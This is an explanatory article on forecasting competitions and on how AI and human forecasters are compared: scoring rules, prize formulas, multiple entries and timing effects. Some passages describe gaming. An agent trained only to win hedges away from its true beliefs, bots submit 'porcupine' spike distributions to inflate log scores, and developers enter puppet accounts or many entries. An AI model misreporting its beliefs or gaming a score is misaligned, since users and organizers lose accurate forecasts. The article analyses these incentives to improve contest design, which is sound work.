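The incentive to distort a single forecast was much weaker after about ten questions. If an entrant changes an honest 50% to 0% or 100% and guesses correctly, a five-question average Brier score improves by 0.05, but a 100-question average improves by only 0.0025. More questions also make skill easier to see. On questions with nearly even odds, a forecaster who knows the true probabilities beats a rival who is always off by ten percentage points about 69% of the time after 25 questions and 98% of the time after 400.

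Large fields weaken this protection, because someone among many entrants is likely to get lucky. In another of Sempere and Lawsen's simulations, 100 forecasters answered 30 questions. The perfect predictor had about a 10% chance of reaching the top five, while skilled forecasters who made five of their forecasts too narrow had about a 15% chance. The winners of Kaggle's 2014 basketball contest put their own chance of winning at about 12% under the most optimistic assumptions, according to Inside Science.

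A very strong forecaster can have a reason to misreport its beliefs, no matter how many questions the contest has. *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* (Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues, 2024) considers a contest in which one entrant knows that each event has either a 10% or a 90% chance, while the others know nothing and always report 50%. The informed entrant has a better chance of winning if it reports 30% and 70% instead. This lowers its average score but makes it less likely to lose to an uninformed entrant.

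With 32 questions, an honest informed entrant beats the others unless at least 10 events go against it, or at least 13 if it hedges. Hedging raises its chance of winning from 99.92% to 99.9995% but makes every forecast 20 points worse. Most people wouldn't bother for such a tiny gain, but an agent trained only to win might. Monroe and colleagues also prove that two contestants will be nearly honest if both have a real chance of winning and are unsure enough about each other's forecasts and the outcomes.

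### Choosing the winner by lottery

An organizer can offer a single prize and still make honesty the best strategy by drawing the winner at random, with better odds for better scores. Witkowski and colleagues prove that this requires some randomness. A contest without it has only finitely many possible results, so some different forecasts, such as 80% and 81%, must win in the same cases. An entrant who believes 80% then has no reason to report 80% rather than 81%.

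In their lottery, each of n entrants has this chance of winning:

(1/n) × (1 + the others' average Brier score − own Brier score)

Entrants can't affect the others' scores, so honest forecasts give them the best chance of winning. The chances always add up to 1. Making each entrant's chance proportional to their score would not work, because the organizer would have to divide by the total of all the scores. That total depends on the outcome, so dividing by it weights scores differently under each outcome and pushes forecasts toward the less likely one.

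The lottery works even if the questions are related and entrants think their rivals know more than they do. It assumes that entrants care only about winning the prize. It also needs a score with fixed limits, such as the Brier score, so it can't use the log score.

The main drawback is that the best forecaster rarely wins. Suppose one of ten agents has an average Brier score of 0.15 and the other nine have 0.20. The best agent's chance of winning is 10.5%, barely better than the 10% it would have in a raffle. With n agents, no agent's chance can exceed 2/n, which is 20% in this example.

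Witkowski and colleagues offer a second version that holds a separate lottery for each question and gives the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster's chance of winning approaches 100% as the number of questions grows, but very slowly. In the ten-agent example, the best agent would need about 26,000 questions for a 98% chance of winning more lotteries than a given rival. Comparing the two agents' average Brier scores would be equally reliable after about 50 questions, if the best agent knows the true probabilities.

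The second version also requires that the questions be independent and that learning about one not change an entrant's beliefs about another. Real tournaments often include related questions, which violate this requirement.

Other researchers accept a small amount of dishonesty. *Efficient Competitions and Online Learning with Strategic Forecasters* (2021) calls a contest approximately truthful if entrants are always better off keeping their forecasts within a set distance of their beliefs.

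Awarding the prize money by lottery can't remove the incentive to finish high on a public leaderboard. Sempere and Lawsen point out that forecasters can enter many contests and publicize only their best results, and they suggest keeping winners anonymous. An AI company that entered to advertise its model would find anonymity hard to accept. Publishing groups of entrants with statistically indistinguishable scores would be more practical and would reduce the gain from moving up one place.

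### Metaculus's squared prizes

Metaculus divides its prize pool among many entrants in proportion to their squared total Peer scores, and anyone with a negative total gets nothing. The next table applies this formula to the totals Metaculus published for four bots in the spring 2026 tournament.

| Bot | Rank | Questions answered | Average Peer score | Total | Prize as a share of the winner's |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
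| GreeneiBot2 | 1 | 288 | 18.9 | 5,442 | 100% |
| Preseen-Atlas | 2 | 290 | 18.3 | 5,293 | 95% |
| Preseen-Chestnut | 5 | 228 | 18.3 | 4,162 | 58% |
| jonahSingerbot | 10 | 270 | 13.9 | 3,750 | 47% |

Second place pays almost as much as first, so a bot has little reason to gamble on overtaking the leader. The formula also rewards answering more questions. The two Preseen bots had almost the same average, but Chestnut answered 62 fewer questions and would earn 38% less than Atlas. In tournaments that average Peer scores over time, starting late similarly reduces a bot's prize because it also lowers the total.

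Metaculus describes the method as "essentially proper" for a tournament with enough independent questions. It isn't exactly proper because squaring rewards variation. If S is an entrant's total, then

E[S²] = (E[S])² + Var(S)

An entrant can therefore gain by making its total less predictable, even if its expected total falls slightly. The published confidence interval for GreeneiBot2 implies that its score varied by about 32 points from question to question. That variation would add only about 1% to the expected square of its total over 288 questions but 57% over five, so the rule suits long tournaments much better than short ones.

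Some entrants still have a reason to gamble near the end. An agent with a negative total loses no money by falling further behind. Metaculus also stopped paying prizes below $50 in tournaments ending after June 1, 2025, so an agent on course for $45 could gain by taking a risk.

### Many entries from one developer

A developer with several entries has more chances to get lucky, particularly if the entries disagree. Suppose a contest includes five questions with even odds. A developer could submit 32 entries that cover every combination of 0% and 100% on those five and give the same forecasts on everything else. One entry is certain to get all five right, and the developer has to do the research only once.

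Lotteries are especially vulnerable to multiple entries. If ten equally good agents compete and one developer adds nine copies of its agent, that developer's chance of winning rises from 10% to 53%. Metaculus's formula pays each entry separately, so a developer with two strong bots can earn two prizes.

Weak duplicates can help too, because they lower the average that a Peer score is measured against. Sempere and Lawsen describe a forecaster who creates puppet accounts to make bad forecasts. This works best on questions that few other people answer. Suppose a forecaster correctly forecasts 80% on a question with no other entrants, and their puppet account forecasts 20%. The main account then has an expected Peer score of +83, more than four times GreeneiBot2's average.

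If everyone answers the same questions, puppets raise all the real entrants' scores by nearly the same amount, which doesn't change their order but can change their prizes. Suppose two bots have totals of 5,000 and 2,500, which earn them 80% and 20% of the money. If puppets add 2,500 to both totals, the split becomes 69% to 31%, so the weaker bot's developer has a reason to enter puppets.

Contests differ in how many entries they allow. Kaggle's 2017 basketball contest allowed each participant two entries. *Kaggle Competition*, a student guide to the 2026 contest, lists a limit of five submissions a day, which restricts how often people can upload forecasts but not necessarily how many count. In Metaculus's spring tournament, the names of the second- and fifth-placed bots suggest they came from the same developer.

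A cap on entries works only if the organizer can tell who owns each account. Letting developers test several bots should be safe if they name one in advance as their official entry and only that bot can win a prize or affect other entrants' Peer scores. Publishing the other bots' results would show how many attempts a developer needed to produce one good score.

### Spikes on whole numbers

Some bot makers have raised their scores by exploiting the format of a question. On numeric questions, forecasters submit a curve showing how likely each value is, and the log score depends on the curve's height at the correct answer. Metaculus had used this format for some questions whose answers had to be whole numbers, such as how many commercial aircraft Airbus would deliver in a month.

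According to Metaculus, some bots put all their probability on whole numbers and none on the values in between, producing a row of spikes it calls a "porcupine distribution". Suppose two bots both think that 6, 7, 8, 9 and 10 are equally likely. One draws a smooth curve, and the other squeezes the probability for each number into a band half as wide, which makes the curve twice as high at every possible answer. The second bot's log score is therefore better by ln 2, or 0.69, which is worth about 35 Peer points on a numeric question, although both bots have made the same prediction.

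Submitting the spikes is honest, since 7.5 aircraft is impossible. But bots can submit any curve through Metaculus's programming interface, while people have to shape theirs by clicking on a screen. The extra points therefore came from the method of entry rather than better forecasting.

When Metaculus discovers the problem, it converts the question to a discrete format, which gives each whole number its own probability. The Airbus question then had 152 possible answers, one for each number from 0 to 150 and one for anything higher. Using this format from the start would be better, because developers could not gain from the spikes before Metaculus discovers the problem.

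## How timing affects comparisons of AI and human forecasters

A comparison of AI and human forecasters can mislead even if no one games the score. If an AI agent forecasts on Monday and a person forecasts on Thursday, or one of them answers far more questions, the result reflects those differences as well as skill.

### Ahead of the market early, behind it late

*TimeSeek* (Lee, Mostafa and Shastri, 2026) collected forecasts from ten language models on 150 yes-or-no Kalshi markets. Each model forecast every market at five points, from 1% to 99% of the way from the market's opening to its close. At each point, it forecast once with web search and once without, for a total of 15,000 forecasts. The models could not see market prices.

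The study compares each model with the market price at the same point, using a skill score:

Skill score = 1 − (model's Brier score / market's Brier score)

A model scores 0 if it matches the market, +0.10 if its Brier score is 10% lower than the market's, and −1 if its Brier score is twice the market's. The table gives the results with web search for five of the ten models, rounded to two decimal places.

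| Model | 1% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 99% | All points pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.17 | +0.06 | −0.14 | −0.17 | −0.83 | −0.07 |
| Kimi K2.5 | +0.12 | −0.02 | −0.31 | −0.58 | −0.94 | −0.21 |
| GPT-5.2 | +0.09 | −0.10 | −0.34 | −0.60 | −0.96 | −0.25 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | −0.08 | −0.25 | −0.37 | −0.51 | −0.73 | −0.31 |
| Qwen3-235B | −0.13 | −0.40 | −0.96 | −1.02 | −1.33 | −0.62 |

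Soon after the market opened, Claude Opus 4.5's Brier score was 17% lower than the market's, and three other models also beat the market price. Just before the close, every model's Brier score was at least 73% higher than the market's. The models' ranking also changed, with Gemini 3 Pro moving from eighth of the ten soon after opening to first just before the close.

The pooled column puts Claude about 7% behind the market, but it doesn't show that Claude was ahead at the first two points and about 14% or more behind at the other three.

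The pooled figure compares the model's total error with the market's total error, so the early points, where the market makes its largest errors, count most. A plain average of the five figures would instead be −0.18 for Claude. Suppose the market's Brier score is 0.20 after opening and 0.02 before the close, while a model's is 0.17 and 0.04. The model's skill scores are +0.15 and −1.00. Their average is −0.43, much worse than the market, but pooling the errors gives +0.05, slightly better than the market.

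Skill scores near the close also make errors look worse than they are, because the score divides by the market's error, which is very small by then. In this example, the model loses 0.02 at the end, less than the 0.03 it gained at the start. On the ten-day question used earlier, an agent that had missed only the last day's news would have a skill score of about −15 on Day 10. Lee and colleagues don't report the raw Brier scores at each point, so it is hard to tell how large the late errors were.

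### Why the opening price is easier to beat

Lee and colleagues suggest that few people trade soon after a market opens, so the price may not reflect public information that a model finds by searching. This is plausible, since half of their markets each had less than about $35,000 in total trading.

Traders also dislike locking up money for a long time. *Can Interest-Bearing Positions Solve the Long-Horizon Problem in Prediction Markets?* (2026) tests this in simulated markets with language models as the traders. Extending the time to settlement from four days to two years made prices less accurate, even though the traders had the same information. Paying interest on their positions removed about 83% of the effect. An AI agent may therefore beat an early price because traders were reluctant to lock up money, rather than because they were badly informed.

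Even when the dates match, the comparison may not be meaningful. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* (2026) compares language models with prices on Manifold, another prediction market. It treats the closing price as an unfair baseline because that price includes news from after the models' training ended, so it also uses the price after the last bet before each model's training cutoff. If nobody had bet by then, it uses the market's initial probability, which is 50% by default, and beating that doesn't show that a model forecasts better than a crowd.

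The design of *TimeSeek* could exaggerate the change over time. *TimeSeek* included only markets that resolved after October 2025, the latest training cutoff among the models, but some had been open for up to 337 days. If a market opened in the spring and closed in November, a model trained on news from the summer had information that traders at the opening did not. GPT-5.2 scored +0.125 against the opening price without web search, better than with search. That score could reflect good judgement, training data from after the markets opened, or luck.

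The design puts the models at a disadvantage near a market's close. Their search tool returned only pages from before the forecast date, while the market price could include news from that day. Missing a day of news can matter a great deal at the end of a three-month market, though it hardly matters at the start.

The early lead is also uncertain because the study gives no confidence intervals. If the market's Brier score after opening was about 0.20, Claude's lead was about 0.033. If Claude and the market typically disagreed by 20 percentage points, the standard error over 150 markets would be about 0.015. Claude was also the best of ten models, and selecting the best performer can inflate its apparent lead. The late deficit is more convincing because all ten models had it, and Prophet Arena also found the market strongest shortly before resolution.

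### Choosing when to forecast

In *Approaching Human-Level Forecasting with Language Models*, Halawi and colleagues (2024) built a system that searched the news and combined forecasts from several model runs. They tested it at five dates per question. Its average Brier score was 0.179, worse than the human crowd's, but it did better than the crowd on questions where the crowd was uncertain. On the questions they used for development, it was also slightly ahead of the crowd at early dates and behind it near the question's close.

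A system that forecasts only in cases where it tends to beat the crowd can score better than the crowd even if it would lose across all cases. This differs from skipping hard questions to improve a raw Brier average, because here the crowd is scored on the same questions. If the selection depends on something known in advance, such as the date or the crowd's forecast, the result can help users decide when to consult the system and when to rely on the crowd. It does not show that the system is better in general.

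Lee and colleagues found the same division with newer models. Claude had a skill score of +0.301 when the market price was between 40% and 60%, and −0.692 when the price was below 10% or above 90%. When Claude and the market differed by more than 20 points, Claude won 81% of the disagreements in the first group and 20% in the second. These groups contain just 68 and 81 forecasts, some of them about the same markets, so the exact percentages are uncertain.

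A different problem, raised by a reader of Halawi and colleagues' work, is that the study gave its five dates equal weight, while Metaculus and INFER weighted a person's forecasts by how long each one stood. Suppose a system forecasts a 100-day question on Days 1, 3, 10, 30 and 60, with expected Brier scores of 0.24, 0.23, 0.21, 0.17 and 0.10. The plain average is 0.190. If each forecast stands until the next one, the time-averaged score is 0.155, because the last forecast covers 41 days and the first covers only two.

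Halawi and his co-authors replied that they hadn't known about the platforms' method. They expected that giving later dates more weight would narrow the gap between their system and the humans. It would if only the system's score were reweighted. If the crowd's score were reweighted too, the gap would probably widen, because the crowd did best near the close. Both scores need the same weights, and even then the choice of weights can determine which is better.

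### Ranks in the Metaculus Cup

The Metaculus Cup is an open tournament in which people and bots forecast the same questions over a season. Metaculus enters some of its own single-prompt bots. The table shows the rank of one of these bots in three seasons, both among all human forecasters and among those who answered more than 75% of the questions.

| Season | Model | Rank among everyone | Rank among frequent forecasters |
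|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 37th of 551 | 37th of 51 |
| Fall 2025 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 23rd of 539 | 23rd of 42 |
| Spring 2026 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 33rd of 1,130 | 33rd of 54 |

In spring 2026, the bot finished in the top 3% of the whole field but in the bottom half of the frequent forecasters, who answered more than 75% of the questions. Its rank is the same in both columns, so everyone who finished ahead of it was a frequent forecaster. Metaculus adds up scores across questions, and someone who answers only a few has little chance of a high total. A claim that the bot was "better than 97% of humans" would therefore mostly reflect differences in how many questions people answered.

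The bot's percentile can also improve while its rank falls. Between fall and spring, the bot fell ten places but moved from the top 5% to the top 3% because the number of participants doubled.

Ranking the bot only against frequent forecasters is also a flawed test of skill. People who keep forecasting for a whole season are probably better than average, and so harder to beat than the public. A better test would compare the bot with each person on the questions and days for which both had a standing forecast.

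More elaborate bots have done much better. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (de Neufville, 2026) reports that a bot from the forecasting company Preseen came third in the spring 2026 Cup. On August 20, bots held five of the top ten places in the summer Cup, including first. De Neufville works with Preseen but calls these rankings "more like exhibition results than stringent head-to-head competitions". The August standings were also provisional, because some questions had not yet resolved.

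Some of the bots' success probably comes from diligence. According to de Neufville, Preseen's agent followed Vatican newsletters for a question about the Pope's travel and read election results in Amharic for a question about Ethiopia. Few people would do that for one question among dozens. The extra work benefits readers, but a score averaged over a whole season can't separate its effect from the effect of judgement.

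### Professionals against the best bots

Metaculus's bot tournaments provide a closer match, because they score professionals and bots on the same questions at the same moment. In spring 2026, professionals and bots had 99 scored questions in common. Metaculus chose the ten best bots using only the other questions, so lucky answers to the shared ones could not get a bot onto the team. It then combined each team's forecasts, using the median on yes-or-no questions.

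The head-to-head score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the bot team's probability for the actual outcome to the professionals'. The bots averaged −1.25, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.87 to 2.37. They would average −1.25 if they gave the right answer 69.1% whenever the professionals gave it 70%. The interval corresponds to a range of 66.7% to 71.7%, so the professionals may have been clearly better or slightly worse.

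The bots trailed by 9 to 20 points in four tournaments from mid-2024 to mid-2025. Wilson reports that they trailed by 0.26 points in the summer 2026 season, a difference far from statistically significant (p = 0.935). The change since spring is not statistically significant either. These results are strong evidence that bots have closed most of the gap since 2025, but they don't show whether bots are now level.

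A gap this small is hard to interpret because the bots and the professionals had different information. The professionals had three days to forecast and the bots answered in the last 90 minutes of that period, so a professional who forecast on the first day and didn't update the forecast was competing against bots with almost three days of extra news.

The 60-day question from the discussion of short windows, which starts at 50% and receives information at a steady rate, gives a rough estimate of this effect. Three days of news improve the Brier score by about 0.0125, or about 2.5 head-to-head points. If the professionals' forecasts were a day and a half old on average, that would have lowered their head-to-head score by about 1.25 points. Their lead over forecasts made on the same dates would then be about twice the published one.

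But the professionals had more time to think, and they could see one another's forecasts and discuss them in the comments. Metaculus hid the bots' forecasts, so the bots could not learn from each other in the same way. It isn't clear which side the arrangement favored overall.

Metaculus could measure the effect of the delay by running each bot a second time whenever a professional submits a forecast, then comparing the pairs. If ten professionals each submitted once on each of 99 questions, each bot would need 990 extra runs. At the $1.40 per question that leading bots spent in fall 2025, those runs would cost about $1,400 per bot.

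Missed questions affect the individual rankings too. Wilson reports that nine of the ten professionals beat every bot in spring when ranked by total score. The bot Preseen-Chestnut averaged 23.2 points on the shared questions, more than six of the professionals, but it answered only 71 of the 99 and came 15th. Ranking by average would have placed it fifth. The confidence interval for its average runs from 11 to 35, so neither rank is good evidence of its skill. In summer, when the ranking again included both people and bots, only four professionals beat every bot.

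The team comparison treats missed questions differently. If one bot misses a question, Metaculus combines the other bots' forecasts, so the team loses that bot's forecast but receives no direct penalty. This is reasonable for judging bots that someone would use as a team, but it would overstate the performance of a single bot that often failed to answer.

### Comparing new models with forecasts from 2024

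AI and human forecasters can also make their predictions years apart. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The institute had last collected superforecasters' predictions in 2024, while new systems answer new questions. To compare the two groups, it uses a statistical adjustment that it acknowledges "grows less reliable over time".

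A better score in 2026 than in 2024 could come from a better forecaster or from easier questions. Forecasters who answered both years' questions can help separate these explanations, but only if their ability hasn't changed. Adjusting for question difficulty in this way also can't show how the 2024 superforecasters would do in 2026 with current AI tools.

In *Not So Fast*, Good Judgment, which sells forecasts by superforecasters, objects to the comparison because the superforecasters worked largely alone and updated little, although discussion and updating are central to how they normally work. This is a fair objection to using the result to choose between forecasting services. It is a weaker objection to comparing one forecast with another, because if only one side updated, that side would have newer information.

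Good Judgment prefers a *Financial Times* test that compared an AI system, the market and superforecasters on US interest-rate decisions. In September 2025, the superforecasters put the probability of a rate cut at 100%, the market put it at a little over 90%, and the AI system was below 90% for a time. The cut happened, but if the market was at 92%, its Brier score was only 0.0064 worse than perfect. One such meeting is very weak evidence of who forecasts better, even when everyone answers at the same time.

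The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with superforecasters for fall 2026. The new round would remove the two-year gap if the humans and the AI systems answered the same questions at the same time.

### A matched comparison

A fair comparison should start by giving everyone the same questions and fixed forecast dates. The organizer should set those dates by counting back from each question's scheduled resolution, for example 60, 30, 7 and 1 days before. The organizer should also record the market price or crowd forecast at the same times and keep every forecast sealed until all have been submitted.

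Comparing AI and human forecasts at a fixed time before resolution is better than comparing them at a fixed percentage of each question's lifetime. In *TimeSeek*, the halfway point is one day before the close of the shortest market and about 168 days before the close of the longest, so a score at that point combines very different forecasting tasks.

Human and AI forecasters should also have the same information cutoff, which is harder to arrange than the same deadline. FutureSearch notes that the models on one of its leaderboards have training cutoffs from June 2025 to May 2026. Models trained closer to the question dates know the recent news better, so they can search more effectively even if they don't know the outcomes. Humans also can't forget what they have read. A live contest in which everyone has current search tools avoids most of these problems. A test on past questions should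 use only questions dated after every model's training cutoff.

*Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* comes close to these conditions, because all its agents forecast as of the same date and are compared with Polymarket's prices just before it. On 54 questions with a matching market, the three best agents scored slightly better than the market. Under Nechepurenko and Shuvalov's assumptions from earlier, 54 questions are only enough to reliably detect an edge of about 0.05 or more, so this slight lead doesn't establish that the agents are better.

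Its main score doesn't penalize missing answers, however. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol declined some questions, mostly political ones, and the benchmark scored each model only on the questions it answered. If GPT-6 Astra had declined ten of the 287 questions, giving it a Brier score of 0.25 on each would lower its rescaled score from 58.4 to about 58.1, a drop equal to a third of its lead over Claude Opus 5.5.

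Assigning a Brier score of 0.25 to each missed question works for ranking forecasters. When comparing AI forecasters with humans, the organizer should also report scores on the questions both sides answered and how many each side missed. The score that includes missed questions shows what a user gets from a forecaster who sometimes doesn't answer, while the score on shared questions shows the quality of the forecasts actually made.

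Some comparisons can't meet these conditions because the forecasts already exist. Their organizers should at least publish when each forecast was made. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) shows expert, crowd and AI forecasts side by side, with a warning that "Forecast coverage and dates differ". It also gives the date of its snapshot of the Metaculus probabilities.

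The organizer should report the difference in raw Brier scores separately for each time to resolution, so that a company that needs forecasts two months ahead, for example, can ignore an AI system's poor score on the last day. The confidence intervals must account for the shared outcome when a question is forecast at several dates. If the organizer also wants a single overall figure, it should choose the weight of each date before seeing the results.
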